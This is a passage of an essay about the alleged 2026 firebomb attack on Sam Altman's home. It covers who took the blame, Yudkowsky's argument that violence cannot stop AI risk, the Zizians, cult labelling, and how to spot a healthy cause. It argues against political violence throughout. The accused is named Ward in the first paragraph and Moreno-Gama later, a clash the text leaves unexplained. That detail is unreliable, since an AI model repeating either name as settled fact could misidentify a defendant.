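After a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial, but Ward said the defense was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. A month before the July hearing, police were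 trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, in case she had helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). Nobody has proved the charges in court, and the law presumes him innocent.

### Who took the blame

On the day of the attack, Marc Andreessen posted a photograph of the murderous cult leader Charles Manson. He wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the logical outcome of the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Altman responded more mildly, saying he understood people's fears about technology and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

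Yudkowsky condemned the attack three days later. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argued that unlawful violence can't prevent the disaster he fears. If one executive died or resigned, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because superintelligence would arrive only slightly later and still kill everyone. He thought only a ban that governments agreed on and enforced in every country would work. Such a ban would rest on force, but people could predict the force and avoid it by obeying the law.

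He added that violence turns the public and politicians against a movement, and accused some accelerationists of trying to provoke it for that reason. He compared violence against AI companies to a parent killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which won't work however desperate the parent is.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but an attacker may well think Altman is helping to cause the disaster and that removing him would gain some time. Yudkowsky's factual claims answer this quite well. But because he thought a moral appeal would leave some people unconvinced, he chose to rely on the argument that violence wouldn't work. That argument won't persuade anyone who becomes convinced, rightly or wrongly, that one particular attack would work.

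In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Robert Wright (2026) wrote that alarming speech can raise the risk of violence, but that speakers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither advocate nor mean to encourage. He also proposed another possible cause of the attack on Altman, the feeling that rich people have blocked the normal political routes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a group that opposes candidates who favor certain AI regulations. Wright saw no reason to give this explanation less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments. That is fair, but nobody outside the case has good evidence for either explanation.

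Andreessen's standard would also apply to his own manifesto, where he writes that slowing AI down can be a form of murder. If an unstable reader attacked a regulator after reading that, most people would want to know a lot more before holding Andreessen legally responsible.

### What a single case can show

A person who feared AI allegedly tried to kill because of that fear, but one attack can't show how often this happens. Suppose a movement has one attack in a year. Even if attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every forty years to more than five a year. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), published four days after the attack, found no clear trend of AI-related violence.

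A single case also can't show what would have happened without the belief. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, fear of AI may have led him to violence he would never otherwise have considered, or the illness may have made him dangerous and the belief may only have determined whom he would attack. The second possibility resembles Krier's claim that people would otherwise have fixed on something else, and it is just as hard to check.

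People also often cite the Zizians as an example against the rationalists. Tech Policy Press describes them as a cult-like group led by Ziz LaSota and linked to six deaths. The group grew out of the Bay Area rationalist community, then broke with it. News reports in 2025 identified the dead as a Border Patrol agent, a landlord in California, a member's parents and two people from the group itself. LaSota's followers worried about AI, but they also held radical views on animal rights. The deaths came out of events such as a rent dispute and a traffic stop, not an attempt to stop an AI company. The case is better evidence of what can happen in a small, isolated group than of what fear of AI does to people.

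To judge the wider movement, researchers would need to know how many people hold the belief and how often similar people without it become violent. They would also have to count the people whom a movement calmed down, who don't appear in the news. An example is a lonely young man who finds friends in a campaign group and learns to write to his representative.

### Calling opponents a cult

Describing strong views on AI as a substitute for religion can do harm too. If someone answers a doomer's argument by saying that she belongs to a cult, onlookers may stop listening to her. They then won't correct her if she is wrong or learn from her if she is right. The same can happen when a doomer dismisses an accelerationist's case for faster medical research as worship of a machine.

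The label may also make a group more like a cult. Rip's results suggest that a threat to people's identity is most likely to make them hateful when they already have an obsessive passion for the cause. Moderate members have other friends and can leave when outsiders sneer at them. The group would then have a larger share of members who can't leave. This is a guess about groups concerned with AI, but it is a good reason to criticize what a group does rather than label it. For example, a worried member can check a warning that the leader tells members to stop speaking to their parents.

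Some groups deserve the word, and avoiding it out of politeness could leave people in danger. Krier's more careful version is less harmful, but using it instead of an answer would end an argument just as effectively.

### Signs of a healthy cause

A person with a job, a family and friends outside the movement can change her mind about AI without losing everything at once. She will also hear from people who find her views odd, which is sometimes useful. If her employer, housemates and partner all share her forecast, doubting it could put her job, home and relationship at risk, so she has a strong reason to suppress her doubts.

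Healthy groups also let members disagree. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service about going to Bay Area parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Brennan called it a very weird social environment, but people with such opposed views still go to the same parties. A good test of a group is how it treats a member who says she now puts the risk of extinction at 5% instead of 50%. If her friends ask why and invite her back the next week, its members can probably tolerate doubt.

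A cause also needs limits on what people may do for it. Greg Epstein told Religion News Service that both camps are so sure of their view of AI that they think it "justifies almost anything". AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack on Altman's home, which is evidence against his claim about them. But the stakes both camps describe make such reasoning tempting. Someone who believes that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people can multiply the two and conclude that it would save 8,000 lives on average. An accelerationist who expects AGI to end disease can do a similar calculation of the lives lost to each day of delay.

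The safest limit is therefore one that people would keep even if they thought breaking it would advance their cause. Such consequence insensitivity may be a fault in a view about AI-generated art, but it makes a rule against killing safer. Someone who is obsessed, frightened or ill is likely to misjudge the chance that violence will succeed, so a rule that depends on that estimate will fail when the person most needs it.
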